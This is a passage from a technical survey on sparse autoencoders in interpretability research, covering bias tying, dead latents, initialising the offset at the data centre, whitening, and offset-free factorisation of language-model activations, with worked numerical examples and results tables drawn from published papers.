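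Tying therefore can't change which offset is best, only where training starts and how it proceeds. A penalty on the encoder bias would break the equivalence, but a penalty on the weights does not. *Stable and Steerable Sparse Autoencoders with Weight Regularization* (2026), for example, penalizes only the two weight matrices.

Researchers use the equivalence in both directions. Rajamanoharan, Conmy and colleagues, in *Improving Sparse Decomposition of Language Model Activations with Gated Sparse Autoencoders*, train in the tied form but set the pre-encoder bias to zero "without loss of generality" in a proof. Lieberum, Rajamanoharan and colleagues (2024), in *Gemma Scope*, released more than 400 autoencoders for Google's Gemma 2 models, trained in the tied form and published in the untied one. During training they also divided the activations by a constant C, so that the mean squared length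 was 1. The published biases undo both steps:

b′ = Cb, b′_enc = C(b_enc − W_enc b),

and the JumpReLU thresholds θ become Cθ. Users can then apply the autoencoder to raw activations without subtracting or rescaling anything.

A paper's equations may therefore not show which form its authors trained. Lieberum and colleagues define their autoencoders in the untied form and mention the tie only among the training details. So the untied equations in *Jumping Ahead* (Rajamanoharan, Lieberum and colleagues, 2024) and in the Qwen3 release by He and colleagues are weak evidence of how either group trained its autoencoders.

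*On Optimality Conditions for Auto-Encoder Signal Recovery* (2016) uses the same cancellation. It notes that an autoencoder can recover a sparse code from data with a fixed vector added to every point if and only if it can recover the code from the original data. This implies that suitable biases exist, but not that training finds them.

Tying the weights means requiring W_enc to be the transpose of W. Unlike tying the biases, this rules out some functions. *Scaling and evaluating sparse autoencoders* attributes weight tying to *Sparse Autoencoders Find Highly Interpretable Features in Language Models* (2023). Bricken and colleagues did not tie the weights, and in a replication published with their paper, Neel Nanda found a median cosine similarity of only 0.5 between a latent's encoder and decoder directions. Many later autoencoders start with W_enc equal to the transpose of W but let the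 two diverge during training.

### Leaving out the encoder bias

The proof requires a free encoder bias. Without one, the tied form is z = σ(W_enc(x − b)), which is the untied form with b′_enc = −W_enc b, so the offset b determines every encoder bias. An activation in GPT-2 small has 768 entries, so in an autoencoder with 131,072 latents, the 768 entries of b would determine all 131,072 encoder biases.

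With a ReLU, this forces every latent to switch on at a boundary that passes through b. It rules out the latent ReLU(x − 4) with b = 3 from the example above, because any latent would have to switch on at exactly 3.

The TopK design in *Scaling and evaluating sparse autoencoders* does leave the bias out. The paper's ReLU baseline has an encoder bias, but its TopK encoder is

z = TopK(W_enc(x − b)).

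An untied TopK encoder with its own bias can therefore compute functions that this one can't. The paper also compares autoencoders with and without the bias on GPT-2 small, using about 131,000 latents with 32 active at a time. The bias didn't change the final reconstruction error, but training converged slightly more slowly without it. The paper suggests that the encoder's learning rate may have confounded the difference in speed.

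A TopK encoder needs the bias less because it already has a threshold, set for each input so that exactly k latents stay on. A ReLU encoder has only its bias to act as a threshold, and *Jumping Ahead* illustrates the drawback. Suppose the input to a latent is 0.5 when a feature is absent and 3 when it is present. Lowering the bias by 0.5 makes the output 0 when the feature is absent, but also reduces it to 2.5 when the feature is present. A JumpReLU with a threshold of 1 outputs 0 and 3, as does TopK if the latent is among the top k only when the feature is present.

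The reduction also affects the offset. If the feature is present 10 percent of the time, the latent's mean is 0.25 with the lowered ReLU bias and 0.3 with JumpReLU. The best b is x̄ − Wz̄, so it lies 0.05 further along the latent's direction for the ReLU version.

### Two meanings of zero

People can mean two things by the zero of a sparse autoencoder. One is the point that the decoder rebuilds from an all-zero code, which is always b. The other is the set of inputs that the encoder maps to an all-zero code. For a tied ReLU encoder, this set contains every x with

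W_enc(x − b) + b_enc ≤ 0 in every entry.

Each latent has one flat boundary, and the inputs that leave all latents off are those on the "off" side of every boundary. The region they form can be large, small or empty.

When the encoder subtracts b from its input, feeding it b leaves only the encoder bias, so b lies in the region where every latent is zero exactly when b_enc ≤ 0 in every entry. In the untied form, where the encoder does not subtract b, the condition is W_enc b + b′_enc ≤ 0. For JumpReLU, the thresholds replace the zeros on the right of both inequalities.

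Two latents are enough to fail the test. For a variable x between −1 and 1, let

z₁ = ReLU((x + 1)/2), z₂ = ReLU((1 − x)/2),

with decoder directions +1 and −1 and b = 0. The reconstruction is z₁ − z₂ = x, which is exact over the whole range. But both entries of b_enc are ½, and at x = 0 both latents equal ½ and cancel. The first latent is off only when x ≤ −1 and the second only when x ≥ 1, so no input turns both off. The decoder has a zero point and the encoder has none.

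An L1 penalty disfavors this autoencoder because its total activity is 1 for every x in the range, while the pair ReLU(x) and ReLU(−x) reconstructs x just as well with a total of |x|. That pair has b_enc = 0 and passes the test. If the penalty is λ‖z‖₁ instead of 2λ‖z‖₁, each active latent in the unlimited-width optimum is λ/2 less than the distance from b, which on a line corresponds to b_enc = −λ/2. A trained autoencoder may not be close to that optimum, so its biases are worth checking.

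With the published Gemma Scope parameters, checking whether b is in the off region requires computing W_enc b + b′_enc and comparing it with the thresholds. The sign of the folded bias b′_enc is not enough, because it can be positive when b is in the off region. For example, if b = −3, the encoder weight is 1 and b_enc = −1, then b is in the off region but b′_enc is +2.

The TopK encoder without a bias always passes, because every latent's input is zero at b. However, there may be hardly any data at b. *Scaling and evaluating sparse autoencoders* reports that the k largest values are almost always positive, so nearly every activation has k active latents. In that case, b is an extrapolation rather than a typical "empty" activation, because it is the result of switching off all the latents, which are almost never all off together on real inputs.

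Some related models have no single zero point. A transcoder predicts the output of a network's feed-forward layer from the layer's input x, instead of rebuilding the input. In *Gemma Scope 2*, McDougall, Conmy and colleagues (2025) train transcoders with a linear shortcut, so the prediction is Wz + b + W_skip x. When all latents are off, the output is b + W_skip x, which varies with the input.

### How training moves the offset

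Let r = x − (Wz + b) be the residual, and let g be the gradient of the loss with respect to the values that enter σ. For a ReLU with an L1 penalty, g_j is λ − 2w_jᵀr if latent j is active and 0 if it is off. In the untied form, b affects only the reconstruction, and its gradient is

−2 × mean of r.

If reconstructions are too low on average in some direction, training raises b in that direction. In the tied form, b also changes the codes, and the gradient becomes

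−2 × mean of r − W_encᵀ × (mean of g).

*Scaling and evaluating sparse autoencoders* saves computation on the second term by summing g over a batch and then multiplying by the encoder weights once.

Suppose an autoencoder fits the points 2, 3 and 5 exactly with b = 1 and codes 1, 2 and 4, and takes one gradient step of size 0.1 with λ = 1 and the weights held at 1. In the untied form, b stays at 1 because the residuals are all zero. The penalty lowers the encoder bias by 0.1, so the codes become 0.9, 1.9 and 3.9. In the tied form, the penalty lowers the encoder bias by the same amount but also raises b to 1.1, so the codes become 0.8, 1.8 and 3.8. Both forms now reconstruct each point 0.1 too low. The L1 penalty thus changes a tied offset directly, but changes an untied one only after it has created a residual.

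The mean of g is also the gradient of the encoder bias. When training converges, this gradient is zero, so the extra term disappears and the mean residual must be zero in the tied form too. The relation b = x̄ − Wz̄ can therefore fail during training of a tied autoencoder, but it holds once both biases have converged. Without an encoder bias, nothing forces the mean of g to zero, so the TopK design could converge with a small nonzero mean residual. The comparison on GPT-2 small suggests that any such error is too small to matter for the overall fit.

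Tying also changes the gradient of the encoder weights, which is the mean of g(x − b)ᵀ in the tied form and of gxᵀ in the untied form. When all activations share a large common vector, the untied gradient has a large component along that vector for any latent whose average g isn't zero. Subtracting a suitable b removes most of this component.

Gated autoencoders use one set of encoder values to determine which latents are on and another to set how strong they are, and put the L1 penalty only on the first. An auxiliary term trains the first set to reconstruct the activation through a frozen copy of the decoder, so that this term can't change W or b through the decoder. But b is also subtracted from the activation before encoding, and as Rajamanoharan, Conmy and colleagues write the equations, the auxiliary term can still change b through the encoder.

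### Where training starts

With random encoder weights and b_enc = 0, every latent's boundary in the tied form initially passes through b. If b is near the middle of the data, each latent is on for some activations and off for others. If instead the data are 102, 103 and 105 and b starts at zero, a latent with a positive encoder weight is on for all three points, and one with a negative weight is off for all three. An untied autoencoder can start the same as a tied one only if its encoder bias begins at −W_enc b. If both biases begin at zero, the two forms are identical at the first step except for their gradients.

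Published starting values fall mostly into two groups:

| Autoencoders | Subtracted before encoding | Starting value of b | Reason given for that value |
|---|---|---|---|
| Bricken and colleagues, 2023 | b | Geometric median | None |
| *Scaling and evaluating sparse autoencoders*, 2024 | b | Geometric median of a sample | Follows Bricken and colleagues |
| Rajamanoharan and colleagues, gated, 2024 | b | Not given | None |
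| Lieberum and colleagues, 2024 | b | Zero | None |
| McDougall and colleagues, 2025 | b | Zero | None |
| *On the Relationship Between Activation Outliers and Feature Death in Sparse Autoencoders*, 2026 | Pre-encoder bias | Geometric median | Outliers distort the mean |

Bricken and colleagues justify their pre-encoder bias with a test on artificial data that had a built-in offset. The autoencoders failed to recover the expected pattern until they had a learned bias at both the encoder input and the decoder output. Bricken and colleagues describe their support for such design choices as intuition and anecdotal evidence, not rigorous ablations. Because the tied and untied forms are equivalent, adding an input bias to an autoencoder that already has encoder and decoder biases does not let it represent anything new. The improvement must then have come from the decoder bias or from easier training,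 and they do not separate the two in their report.

Bricken and colleagues learned an offset and initialized it in the middle of the data, even though they used neuron activations taken after a ReLU, which have a natural zero.

The appendix to their paper specifies the geometric median, not the mean, as does *Tied Biases (Pre-Encoder and Post-Decoder)*, the AI Safety Foundation's documentation for an open-source implementation. *Breaking the Block* (2025), which trains autoencoders on chat models, also starts the decoder bias at the geometric median, which it computes with Weiszfeld's algorithm. The algorithm begins at the mean and repeatedly takes a weighted average of the points, weighting each by the inverse of its distance from the current estimate. For the points 2, 3 and 5, the estimates are 3.33, 3.10, 3.01 and so on, approaching the median, 3.

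Only the 2026 study of outliers argues for the median over the mean. On the four models where outliers distort the mean, the mean is 1.7 to 5.5 times as long as the geometric median, and on three of them it also points in a quite different direction (cosine similarity 0.29 to 0.72). Trimmed means and coordinate-wise medians worked about as well, but the authors preferred the geometric median because it needs no trimming fraction and is "affine-equivariant". That term is slightly too strong, since the geometric median moves with the data under shifts, rotations and uniform rescaling, but not under every stretch along a single axis.

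Initializing the decoder bias to zero has become common in newer recipes. Both Gemma Scope releases do this, as does a January 2025 update in the Transformer Circuits Thread, where Anthropic publishes interpretability research. The January update also adds a small penalty on latents that stay off, which gives the encoder a gradient even where a ReLU or JumpReLU would give none.

A rough calculation suggests that Gemma Scope's training runs are long enough for the offset b to move from zero to the data mean. After rescaling, the mean squared length of an activation is 1, so the data mean is at most 1 away from zero. If that distance is spread evenly over the roughly 2,300 entries of an activation in the smaller Gemma 2 model, each entry of b has to move by about 0.02. The optimizer, Adam, changes each entry by roughly the learning rate, 0.00007, per step when the gradients keep the same sign,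 so this takes about 300 steps. If the whole distance is in a single entry, it takes about 14,000 steps. The shortest runs have nearly a million. The starting value could still affect the result, because the latents begin to specialize while b is moving.

For chat models, McDougall and colleagues instead continue training an autoencoder already fitted to the base model, so b starts at the offset that autoencoder learned.

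### Other changes to the zero point

The strongest reason for tying the pre-encoder bias to the decoder bias is that an autoencoder reconstructs the same activation it takes as input, so a good center for the reconstructions is also a reasonable center for the encoder. Lieberum and colleagues drop the pre-encoder bias for transcoders because a transcoder's inputs and outputs belong to different spaces, and an offset fitted to a layer's outputs has no particular meaning when subtracted from its inputs.

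Sharma (2026), in *Analyzing Visual Aircraft Representations with Sparse Autoencoders*, subtracts the mean of the training activations once, then trains an untied autoencoder with 8,192 latents on the result. The stated aim is for the latents to capture variation around the average instead of a shared offset. The encoder weights get gradients from centered data, as they do with a tied bias near the mean, but the subtracted vector stays fixed during training.

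After the data mean x̄ is subtracted, the decoder still has its own bias b, so the offset in the original coordinates is x̄ + b, which can differ from the mean. For example, the points 2, 3 and 5 have centered values of −1.33, −0.33 and 1.67. An exact fit with one upward latent that is off at the lowest point has b = −1.33, so the offset is 2. Dorrell shows that if b takes its best value for each choice of codes and dictionary, the reconstruction error depends only on the data and codes with their means subtracted, so subtracting the data mean beforehand doesn't change the best fit.

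*Scaling and evaluating sparse autoencoders* describes a preprocessing step that subtracts from each activation the average of that activation's own entries, then scales the result to length one. The vector (5, 1, 3), for example, becomes (2, −2, 0) and then (0.71, −0.71, 0). The average subtracted generally differs between activations, so this isn't centering in the sense used here, and b still has to represent whatever the scaled activations have in common. Converting a reconstruction back to the original units multiplies the contribution of b by the length the activation had before scaling, so an activation twice as long has twice the offset. Gemma Scope divides every activation by the same constant, so its offset is a single fixed vector.

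## Measured effects of centering on training

With identical training settings, a TopK autoencoder can end up with almost no dead latents on GPT-2 but 72 percent dead latents on AlphaFold3, a network that predicts protein structures. Elana Simon, Etowah Adams and James Zou report this contrast in *On the Relationship Between Activation Outliers and Feature Death in Sparse Autoencoders* and trace most of it to the starting value of b. If b starts at zero and the activations lie far from zero, most latents are dead before training begins. Starting b at the center of the data avoids this.

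### Latents that start dead

The encoder in these experiments subtracts b from each activation, and by default all biases start at zero. A latent's input is then w·x, where w stands here for its encoder weights, initially a random vector of length one. Writing μ for the data mean (x̄ in earlier sections), we can split this input into two parts:

w·x = w·μ + w·(x − μ).

The term w·μ is the same for every activation, and only w·(x − μ) depends on what the network is processing. Suppose one entry of every activation is about 1,000, while the other entries vary around zero with a standard deviation of 1. A latent with a weight of 0.01 on the large entry has a constant term of about 10. Its varying term rarely goes beyond ±4, so the latent is on for every activation. A latent with a weight of −0.01 is always off. Only latents with a weight very close to zero on that entry respond to the rest of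 the activation.

A latent that is always off gets no gradient on its own encoder weights or its own encoder bias, so it can't correct itself.

Simon and colleagues measure the severity of the problem by

γ = ‖μ‖ / ‖σ‖,

where σ lists the standard deviation of each entry. Since ‖σ‖² is the mean squared distance of the activations from their mean, γ compares the distance from zero to the mean with the distance from the mean to a typical activation. For the points 2, 3 and 5, γ is 2.7. For 102, 103 and 105, it is 83, although the points are spaced in the same way. If b starts somewhere other than zero, the constant becomes w·(μ − b), and the ratio that matters is ‖μ − b‖/‖σ‖.

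### The share of dead latents before training

In d dimensions, the dot product of a random unit vector with a fixed vector v is approximately normal, with mean zero and standard deviation ‖v‖/√d. The constants w·μ therefore have a standard deviation of ‖μ‖/√d across latents. For any one latent, Simon and colleagues also treat the varying part as normal, with a standard deviation of about ‖σ‖/√d across activations.

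A latent with a negative constant survives under ReLU if at least one activation pushes its input above zero. Among N activations, we expect exactly one to have a varying part more than C standard deviations above zero, where

C = Φ⁻¹(1 − 1/N)

and Φ is the cumulative distribution function of the standard normal distribution. For N = 100,000, C is about 4.26. A latent is therefore dead if its constant is below −C‖σ‖/√d. Dividing this by the standard deviation of the constants gives the share of dead latents:

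Φ(−C/γ).

The number of dimensions cancels, so γ can be compared between networks of different sizes. The number of activations has little effect, since C is 3.7 for 10,000 activations and 4.8 for a million.

In a TopK autoencoder, a latent can also be dead because its input, although sometimes positive, is never among the k largest. When γ is large, the constants determine the ranking almost completely, and nearly the same k latents come out on top for every activation. The bar is then not zero but the constant that only k of the n latents exceed. This bar is t_k‖μ‖/√d, with t_k = Φ⁻¹(1 − k/n), and the share of dead latents becomes

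Φ(t_k − C/γ).

For 8,192 latents with 64 active at a time, t_k is 2.42, and the two formulas give:

| γ | Dead under ReLU | Dead under TopK |
|---|---|---|
| 1 | 0.001% | about 3% |
| 8 | 29.7% | 97% |
| 15 | 38.8% | 98% |

The TopK formula is accurate only when γ is above about 3, so its value for γ = 1 is rough. At γ = 15, about 135 of the 8,192 latents remain to fill the 64 places on every activation. As γ grows further, the ReLU share approaches 50 percent, because half of all random directions point away from the mean. The TopK share approaches 99.2 percent, which leaves 64 latents.

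Sparse features on their own would not produce such values. Suppose m features have perpendicular unit directions and are each present independently with probability p. Measured from the true zero, where no feature is present, the mean has squared length mp² and the total variance is mp(1 − p), so

γ = √(p/(1 − p)),

however many features there are. That is 0.33 for features present 10 percent of the time, and below 1 for any features present less than half the time. By this calculation, which is not in the paper, a γ of 8 or 15 means either that the activations share a large constant vector or that the features' directions have a large component in common.

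### Tests on synthetic and real activations

Simon and colleagues first tested the formulas on synthetic data with 50 entries per activation. They drew 100 random feature directions, summed five at a time with positive strengths, and put a constant in one entry. Raising the constant always raised the share of dead latents, and the share under ReLU followed the formula closely. They got the same curves when they held the mean fixed and changed the spread, which confirms that the share depends on the ratio of the mean to the spread.

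They then measured γ and the share of latents dead at initialization in 454 layers of 19 networks trained on language, images, proteins or genomes. The rank correlation between the two was 0.82 for latents dead under ReLU and 0.89 for TopK. A rank correlation only tests the order of the layers, and the predicted shares themselves are sometimes too high, because real activations can have more extreme values than a normal distribution. In layer 29 of ESM3, a protein language model, the largest varying part among 100,000 activations was typically 8 standard deviations, compared with 4.3 for a normal distribution. These rare activations switch on some latents that the formula counts as dead.

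The correlations also depend on how γ is measured. Simon and colleagues first rescale every activation to a standard length, because stretching a single activation doesn't change which of its latents rank highest, whereas a few very long activations inflate σ and make γ look small. Without the rescaling, the correlation within one vision model, DINOv3-7B, was negative (−0.61). The argument for rescaling is sound, and γ computed from raw activations may be misleadingly low.

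### Why training is slow to correct the offset

Since b is trainable, training could move it to the mean and remove the constants. On synthetic data with γ up to 5, b covered about 99 percent of the distance to the mean within 200,000 steps. After 2 million steps, it had covered about 90 percent with γ around 20, but only 50 to 70 percent with γ of 30 or more, where 75 to 90 percent of the latents were still dead at the end.

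If b covers 90 percent of a γ of 20, the ratio ‖μ − b‖/‖σ‖ is 2, and fewer than 2 percent of randomly initialized latents would be dead under ReLU. If b covers only 50 to 70 percent of a γ of 30, the ratio is between 9 and 15, and 32 to 39 percent would be dead.

One reason for the delay is that latents that are already active can represent the mean faster than b can. Unlike the gradient of a bias, the gradient of an encoder weight includes a factor of the input, which is large when the mean is large. With γ fixed at 20, the ratio of the weight gradient to the bias gradient grew in proportion to ‖μ‖. Once the active latents represent the mean, little residual is left to move b. The sum b + Wz̄ is soon close to x̄, but most of the mean is in Wz̄. This is the shift described in the section on exact fits, in which a latent that never reaches zero acts as an offset.

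Simon and colleagues isolated this effect by training b alone, with all the weights frozen, again at a γ of 20. It covered 99 percent of the distance in about 120,000 steps, compared with 87 percent after a million steps of normal training. The estimate for Gemma Scope in the previous section did not account for this competition, but those runs would probably be long enough even if the competition slowed b down tenfold.

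The length of the mean matters even when γ is the same, because each training step can move b only a limited distance. AlphaFold3 and layer 9 of ESM3 both have a γ of about 15, and in both about 98 percent of latents start dead. But the mean has a length of about 80,000 in AlphaFold3 and 500 in ESM3. After the same amount of training, 98 percent of latents were still dead in AlphaFold3 and 83 percent in ESM3. At a learning rate of 0.001, the highest in these experiments, an optimizer such as Adam can move each entry of b by about 100 in 100,000 steps. That fits the measurements on three real networks, including AlphaFold3, where b had covered less than 0.3 percent of the distance to the mean after 100,000 steps.

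In a further test at a γ of 20, Simon and colleagues fixed b at its starting value and trained everything else. The dead latents that had only been outranked revived within about 200,000 steps, as in normal training, because the active latents shrank and stopped outranking them. The latents whose inputs were always negative stayed dead for the entire run. In normal training they slowly recovered as b moved, because all latents share b and the active ones can change it.

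The usual remedy for dead latents doesn't train this second group. *Scaling and evaluating sparse autoencoders* introduced an auxiliary loss, AuxK, that trains dead latents to reconstruct what the active ones miss. AuxK first applies a ReLU to the latents' inputs, so a latent with a negative input gets no gradient from this loss. In the experiments, b approached the mean at the same pace with and without AuxK.

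AuxK still reduces the number of dead latents at moderate γ, because it prevents new ones. When the active latents shrink, some of their inputs fall below zero and stay there. These newly dead latents offset about half of the revivals at a γ of 20, and nearly all of them at 30 or more. When γ is between about 10 and 20, AuxK keeps the revived latents' inputs above zero. When γ is 30 or more, most of the latents with negative inputs have had them from the start, and AuxK makes little difference.

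### Starting b at the center

Setting b to the center of the data before training removes the constants immediately. On ESM3, the share of latents dead at initialization fell from 83 percent to nearly zero, and on AlphaFold3 it fell from 98 percent to under 5 percent. At a middle layer of ESM3 with a γ of about 8, about 75 percent of latents were dead at the end of training when b started at zero, or 25 percent with AuxK. When b started at the center, almost none were dead at any stage.

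Centering also makes the surviving latents more useful. On synthetic data with a γ of 40, Simon and colleagues matched each true feature direction to its most similar dictionary column and averaged the cosine similarities. The average was 0.97 with a centered start and 0.38 without. A dictionary of 100 random directions in 50 dimensions would score about 0.35, so the uncentered autoencoder had learned almost nothing about the true directions.

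For ESM3, they counted how many of 187 annotated protein properties at least one latent could identify with an F1 score above 0.7 (the F1 score combines precision and recall):

| Number of latents | b starts at zero | b starts at the center |
|---|---|---|
| 2,048 | 61 | 100 |
| 4,096 | 69 | 121 |
| 8,192 | 73 | 127 |

A centered autoencoder with 2,048 latents identified more properties than an uncentered one four times as large. The test covers one layer of one network. Simon and colleagues chose the 187 properties from a list of 833 because individual features of an older protein model had already identified them moderately well. That choice affects the counts more than the comparison, since both kinds of autoencoder were tested on the same properties.

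Centering has little effect on autoencoders trained on the middle layers of GPT-2 and Pythia, two families of language models with a small γ in those layers. Without centering, a third of the latents at layer 11 of GPT-2 start dead, but autoencoders trained on the middle layer end up with almost no dead latents, with or without centering. Training apparently handles a small offset by itself.

ReLU and JumpReLU autoencoders also benefit from centering, although their sparsity is harder to control. With JumpReLU, centering reduced dead latents on the vision model DINOv2-L from 63 percent to zero. It also eliminated dead latents on AlphaFold3, but more than 640 latents were active at a time instead of the intended 64. A centered start doesn't protect latents from a strong sparsity penalty. At the highest L1 strength Simon and colleagues tried on an image generator, about 80 percent of the latents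 died during training, although none were dead at the start.

All these comparisons measure how well training reaches a good solution, and they do not establish which offset is the true one. The centered and uncentered autoencoders have the same encoder and decoder, and b is trainable in both, so in principle they could learn the same offset. Dorrell's analysis implies that the initial value of b does not affect which solution is optimal.

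Starting b at the true zero might have worked just as well. By the ReLU formula, any b within a distance ‖σ‖ of the mean leaves only about 0.001 percent of latents dead. For the sparse, perpendicular features described above, the true zero is always within that distance, so a low share of dead latents isn't evidence that the mean is a better starting point than the true zero.

The synthetic data could have tested this more directly because they have a built-in offset, the constant in one entry. The features only add to this offset, so the mean differs from it. Based on the published settings, the mean should be about 0.65 from the offset and about 3.1 from a typical activation. Simon and colleagues report how close b comes to the mean and how well the directions match, but not whether b moves toward the offset when it starts at the mean.

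### Mean or geometric median

The center need not be the mean. Simon and colleagues use the geometric median, and the choice matters for the four networks in which a few extremely long activations distort the mean. The table gives the share of latents dead at initialization, at the layer of each network where the two choices differ most:

| Network | No centering | Mean | Geometric median |
|---|---|---|---|
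| DINOv3-B (images) | 57.6% | 91.7% | 0.0% |
| DINOv3-7B (images) | 87.6% | 59.0% | 2.3% |
| ModernBERT (language) | 55.1% | 89.0% | 0.0% |
| ModernBERT-Large (language) | 34.5% | 88.3% | 0.0% |

In three of the four cases, subtracting the mean was worse than subtracting nothing. The mean in those cases has a much larger norm than the geometric median, so subtracting it overshoots the typical activation and gives nearly all activations a new shared offset.

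Here the geometric median is only a convenient starting point near most of the data, whereas in the section on sparsity penalties it was the best final offset.

### When centering is not enough

In the genome model Evo1, centering reduced the share of latents dead at initialization from 96 to 73 percent, and about 58 percent were still dead after training. Simon and colleagues report this result in their paper, but they write in their lay summary for the conference that centering eliminated dead latents in every network they tested.

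Evo1's activations have 4,096 entries, but four principal components account for 99 percent of the variance. After centering, a latent's input varies strongly only if its weights line up with one of those four directions. Such latents fill nearly all the places among the k largest, and the others are dead because they never rank high enough to activate. The effect was milder in the early layers of four other networks, where 21 to 26 percent of latents were dead after centering.

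Wang, Ge and colleagues (2025), in *Dimensional Collapse in Transformer Attention Outputs*, linked dead latents to activations that occupy only part of their space. They measured how much of the space activations occupy by the effective rank, which is low when a few directions account for most of the variance. In the language models they studied, the outputs of attention layers had an effective rank of about 60 percent of the number of dimensions, compared with about 90 percent for most other activations. Published autoencoders for Llama 3.1 had the most dead latents where the effective rank was lowest.

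Their remedy leaves the data unchanged and initializes all the dictionary columns and encoder weights within the directions of highest variance. Together with a modified optimizer, this reduced dead latents from 87 percent to under 1 percent in an autoencoder with a million latents. For Evo1, Simon and colleagues found that this initialization helped only when they restricted the starting directions to one or two dimensions, which defeats the purpose of a large dictionary.

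### Whitening

The other remedy is whitening, which here means subtracting the mean, rotating the activations onto their principal components and scaling each component to the same variance. This left no dead latents at initialization in any of the 19 networks, including Evo1. Rescaling the original entries without the rotation reduced the share of dead latents in Evo1 only from 73 to 49 percent, because the entries are strongly correlated.

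Simon and colleagues recommend whitening when the effective rank of the centered activations is below about 2 percent of the number of dimensions. Their own results suggest that whitening is not always needed below this threshold, since three of the layers they list are below 2 percent but have at most 2.3 percent dead latents after centering alone.

Whitening may help even where dead latents aren't the problem. Sarawatula and Klindt (2025), in *Data Whitening Improves Sparse Autoencoder Learning*, trained autoencoders on Pythia-160M and Gemma-2-2B with and without it, and compared them on a standard set of tests called SAEBench. These are the averages over all widths and sparsity levels (higher is better):

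| Test | ReLU | ReLU, whitened | TopK | TopK, whitened |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Share of variance explained | 0.813 | 0.772 | 0.837 | 0.794 |
| Classifying texts with one latent | 0.757 | 0.812 | 0.754 | 0.809 |
| Removing a spurious correlation | 0.176 | 0.271 | 0.311 | 0.304 |
| Removing one class without affecting others | 0.021 | 0.098 | 0.141 | 0.152 |

Whitening made reconstructions slightly worse but made single latents better at classification. Only ReLU autoencoders show large gains in the last two rows, and even with whitening they score lower than TopK autoencoders without it. The changes for TopK in those rows are within the noise.

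Whitening includes subtracting the mean, and Sarawatula and Klindt did not train autoencoders on activations that were centered but not whitened, so their results can't separate the two effects. *Massive Activations Confound Sparse Autoencoders* centers the activations for all its autoencoders and compares results with and without whitening, but only for reconstruction. It measures the share of variance left unexplained outside the single direction of highest variance. On Qwen-2.5-7B, where that direction holds 99.9 percent of the variance, whitening lowered the unexplained share from 32.3 to 19.6 percent. On GPT-2, Pythia-1.4B and Gemma-2-2B, whitening changed it by about 0.3 percentage points or less. As with dead latents, whitening helped most where a few directions hold most of the variance.

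Simon and colleagues point out that whitening also changes the loss, since an error in a low-variance direction then counts as much as one in a high-variance direction. They attribute the SAEBench gains to this reweighting. However, Sarawatula and Klindt convert each reconstruction back to the original coordinates before computing the error, so their errors keep the original weights. Whitening changes their sparsity penalty instead. The penalty on a latent for moving the reconstruction by one standard deviation is the same in any direction, whereas without whitening it depends on the distance moved.

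Unlike centering, whitening can change which offset is best when there is an L1 penalty, because stretching the data along one axis can move the geometric median relative to the points. For the points (0, 0), (1, 0) and (0, 1), the geometric median is at (0.21, 0.21). If we stretch the first coordinate tenfold, find the geometric median and then undo the stretch, we get (0.03, 0.45) instead.

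## Language-model studies with no offset, or with more than one

The autoencoders in the last two sections add the same offset to every reconstruction. Some studies of language models use no offset, and others fit a separate offset for each token or each region of activation space.

### Neuron activations without an offset

Leaving out the offset makes most sense for neuron activations in a network's feed-forward (MLP) layers, where zero is already a natural origin. Such a layer computes an activation a_i for each neuron and outputs the sum of all a_i v_i, where v_i is a fixed vector for neuron i. A neuron with zero activation therefore adds nothing to the output. This is true both for ReLU and for the smoother activation functions used in many language models, which can also go negative.

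In *Constructing Interpretable Features from Compositional Neuron Groups*, Shafran, Geiger and Geva apply semi-nonnegative factorization, X ≈ WZ, to MLP activations from Llama 3.1 8B, Gemma 2 2B and GPT-2 Small. Their method has no offset and does not subtract the mean. They fit 100 to 400 latents to activations from 200 sentences illustrating 20 concepts. During training they keep only the largest 1 percent of the entries in each dictionary column (5 percent for GPT-2).

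But a neuron's average activation can be nonzero. GPT-2's activation function, GELU, averages 0.28 when its inputs follow a standard normal distribution. Without an offset, the latents have to represent the average pattern or leave it in the residual. The 1 percent rule makes this pattern hard to represent, because 100 such columns can cover each neuron only once on average. To represent a constant pattern across all the neurons, every latent would have to be on for every token.

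The method still did well in tests. More than 75 percent of its latents responded more to sentences about their concept than to neutral ones. Amplifying a latent's direction while the model was writing moved the text toward the concept more successfully than doing the same with SAE latents. These comparisons don't show whether leaving out the offset helped, since the SAEs also differed in their training method and sparsity rule. According to Barez and colleagues, semi-nonnegative factorization is competitive with SAEs in small evaluations but has rarely been compared with them systematically at large scale.

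One of the experiments suggests that a single offset would not capture everything that activations share. In GPT-2 Large, the dictionary columns for the seven days of the week share a core set of neurons. Amplifying this core raised the model's scores for all seven day names by 4.7 to 6.0. Amplifying the neurons unique to Monday raised the score for "Monday" by 2.0 and lowered the scores for the other six days. The core resembles the torso in the Swimmer images, which can appear in every column of a group. But a global offset can't capture the core, because only tokens for days of the week share it.

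### The origin of the residual stream

The residual stream is the running sum to which each layer adds its output. Each layer normalizes this sum before using it, and the two common normalization methods treat the origin differently.

LayerNorm, which GPT-2 and Pythia use, subtracts the average of an activation's own entries and divides by their standard deviation. RMSNorm, which Llama and Gemma use, only divides by the root mean square of the entries. Both then multiply each entry by a learned scale, and LayerNorm also adds a learned bias. Before those learned steps, the vector (5, 1, 3) becomes (1.22, −1.22, 0) under LayerNorm and (1.46, 0.29, 0.88) under RMSNorm. Adding 10 to every entry of the original vector doesn't change the LayerNorm result, but it changes the RMSNorm result to (1.14, 0.84, 0.99).

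So LayerNorm's output doesn't depend on where the origin lies along the direction in which all entries change equally. In every other direction, the origin affects the output of both methods, because doubling an activation leaves the result the same (apart from the effect of a small constant that prevents division by zero), while adding a vector generally changes it. The next layer therefore receives directions measured from zero, but zero isn't necessarily the point where no concept is present.

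It also means we can't subtract an offset and pass the result to the network. RMSNorm turns (100, 1) and (100, −1) into (1.41, 0.014) and (1.41, −0.014). Without the shared 100, the second entries would be 1.41 and −1.41, a hundred times larger. A dictionary can describe activations with any offset, but we have to add the offset back before passing the activations to the next layer.

Jorgensen, Cope and colleagues (2023), in *Improving Activation Steering in Language Models with Mean-Centring*, measured how far the residual stream lies from the origin by averaging the cosine similarity over pairs of activations. If activations have similar lengths, this average is approximately

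γ² / (1 + γ²),

where γ is the length of the mean divided by the typical distance from it, as in the previous section. The average was above zero at every layer of the four GPT-2 models. It was substantial in GPT-J and GPT-NeoX, and much lower but still positive in two Llama 2 models.

*A Concept-Based Explainability Framework for Large Multimodal Models* uses an L1 penalty and no offset. If the data are not centered, representing the vector that all activations share adds to the penalty on every data point, as in an SAE without a decoder bias.

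### An offset for each token

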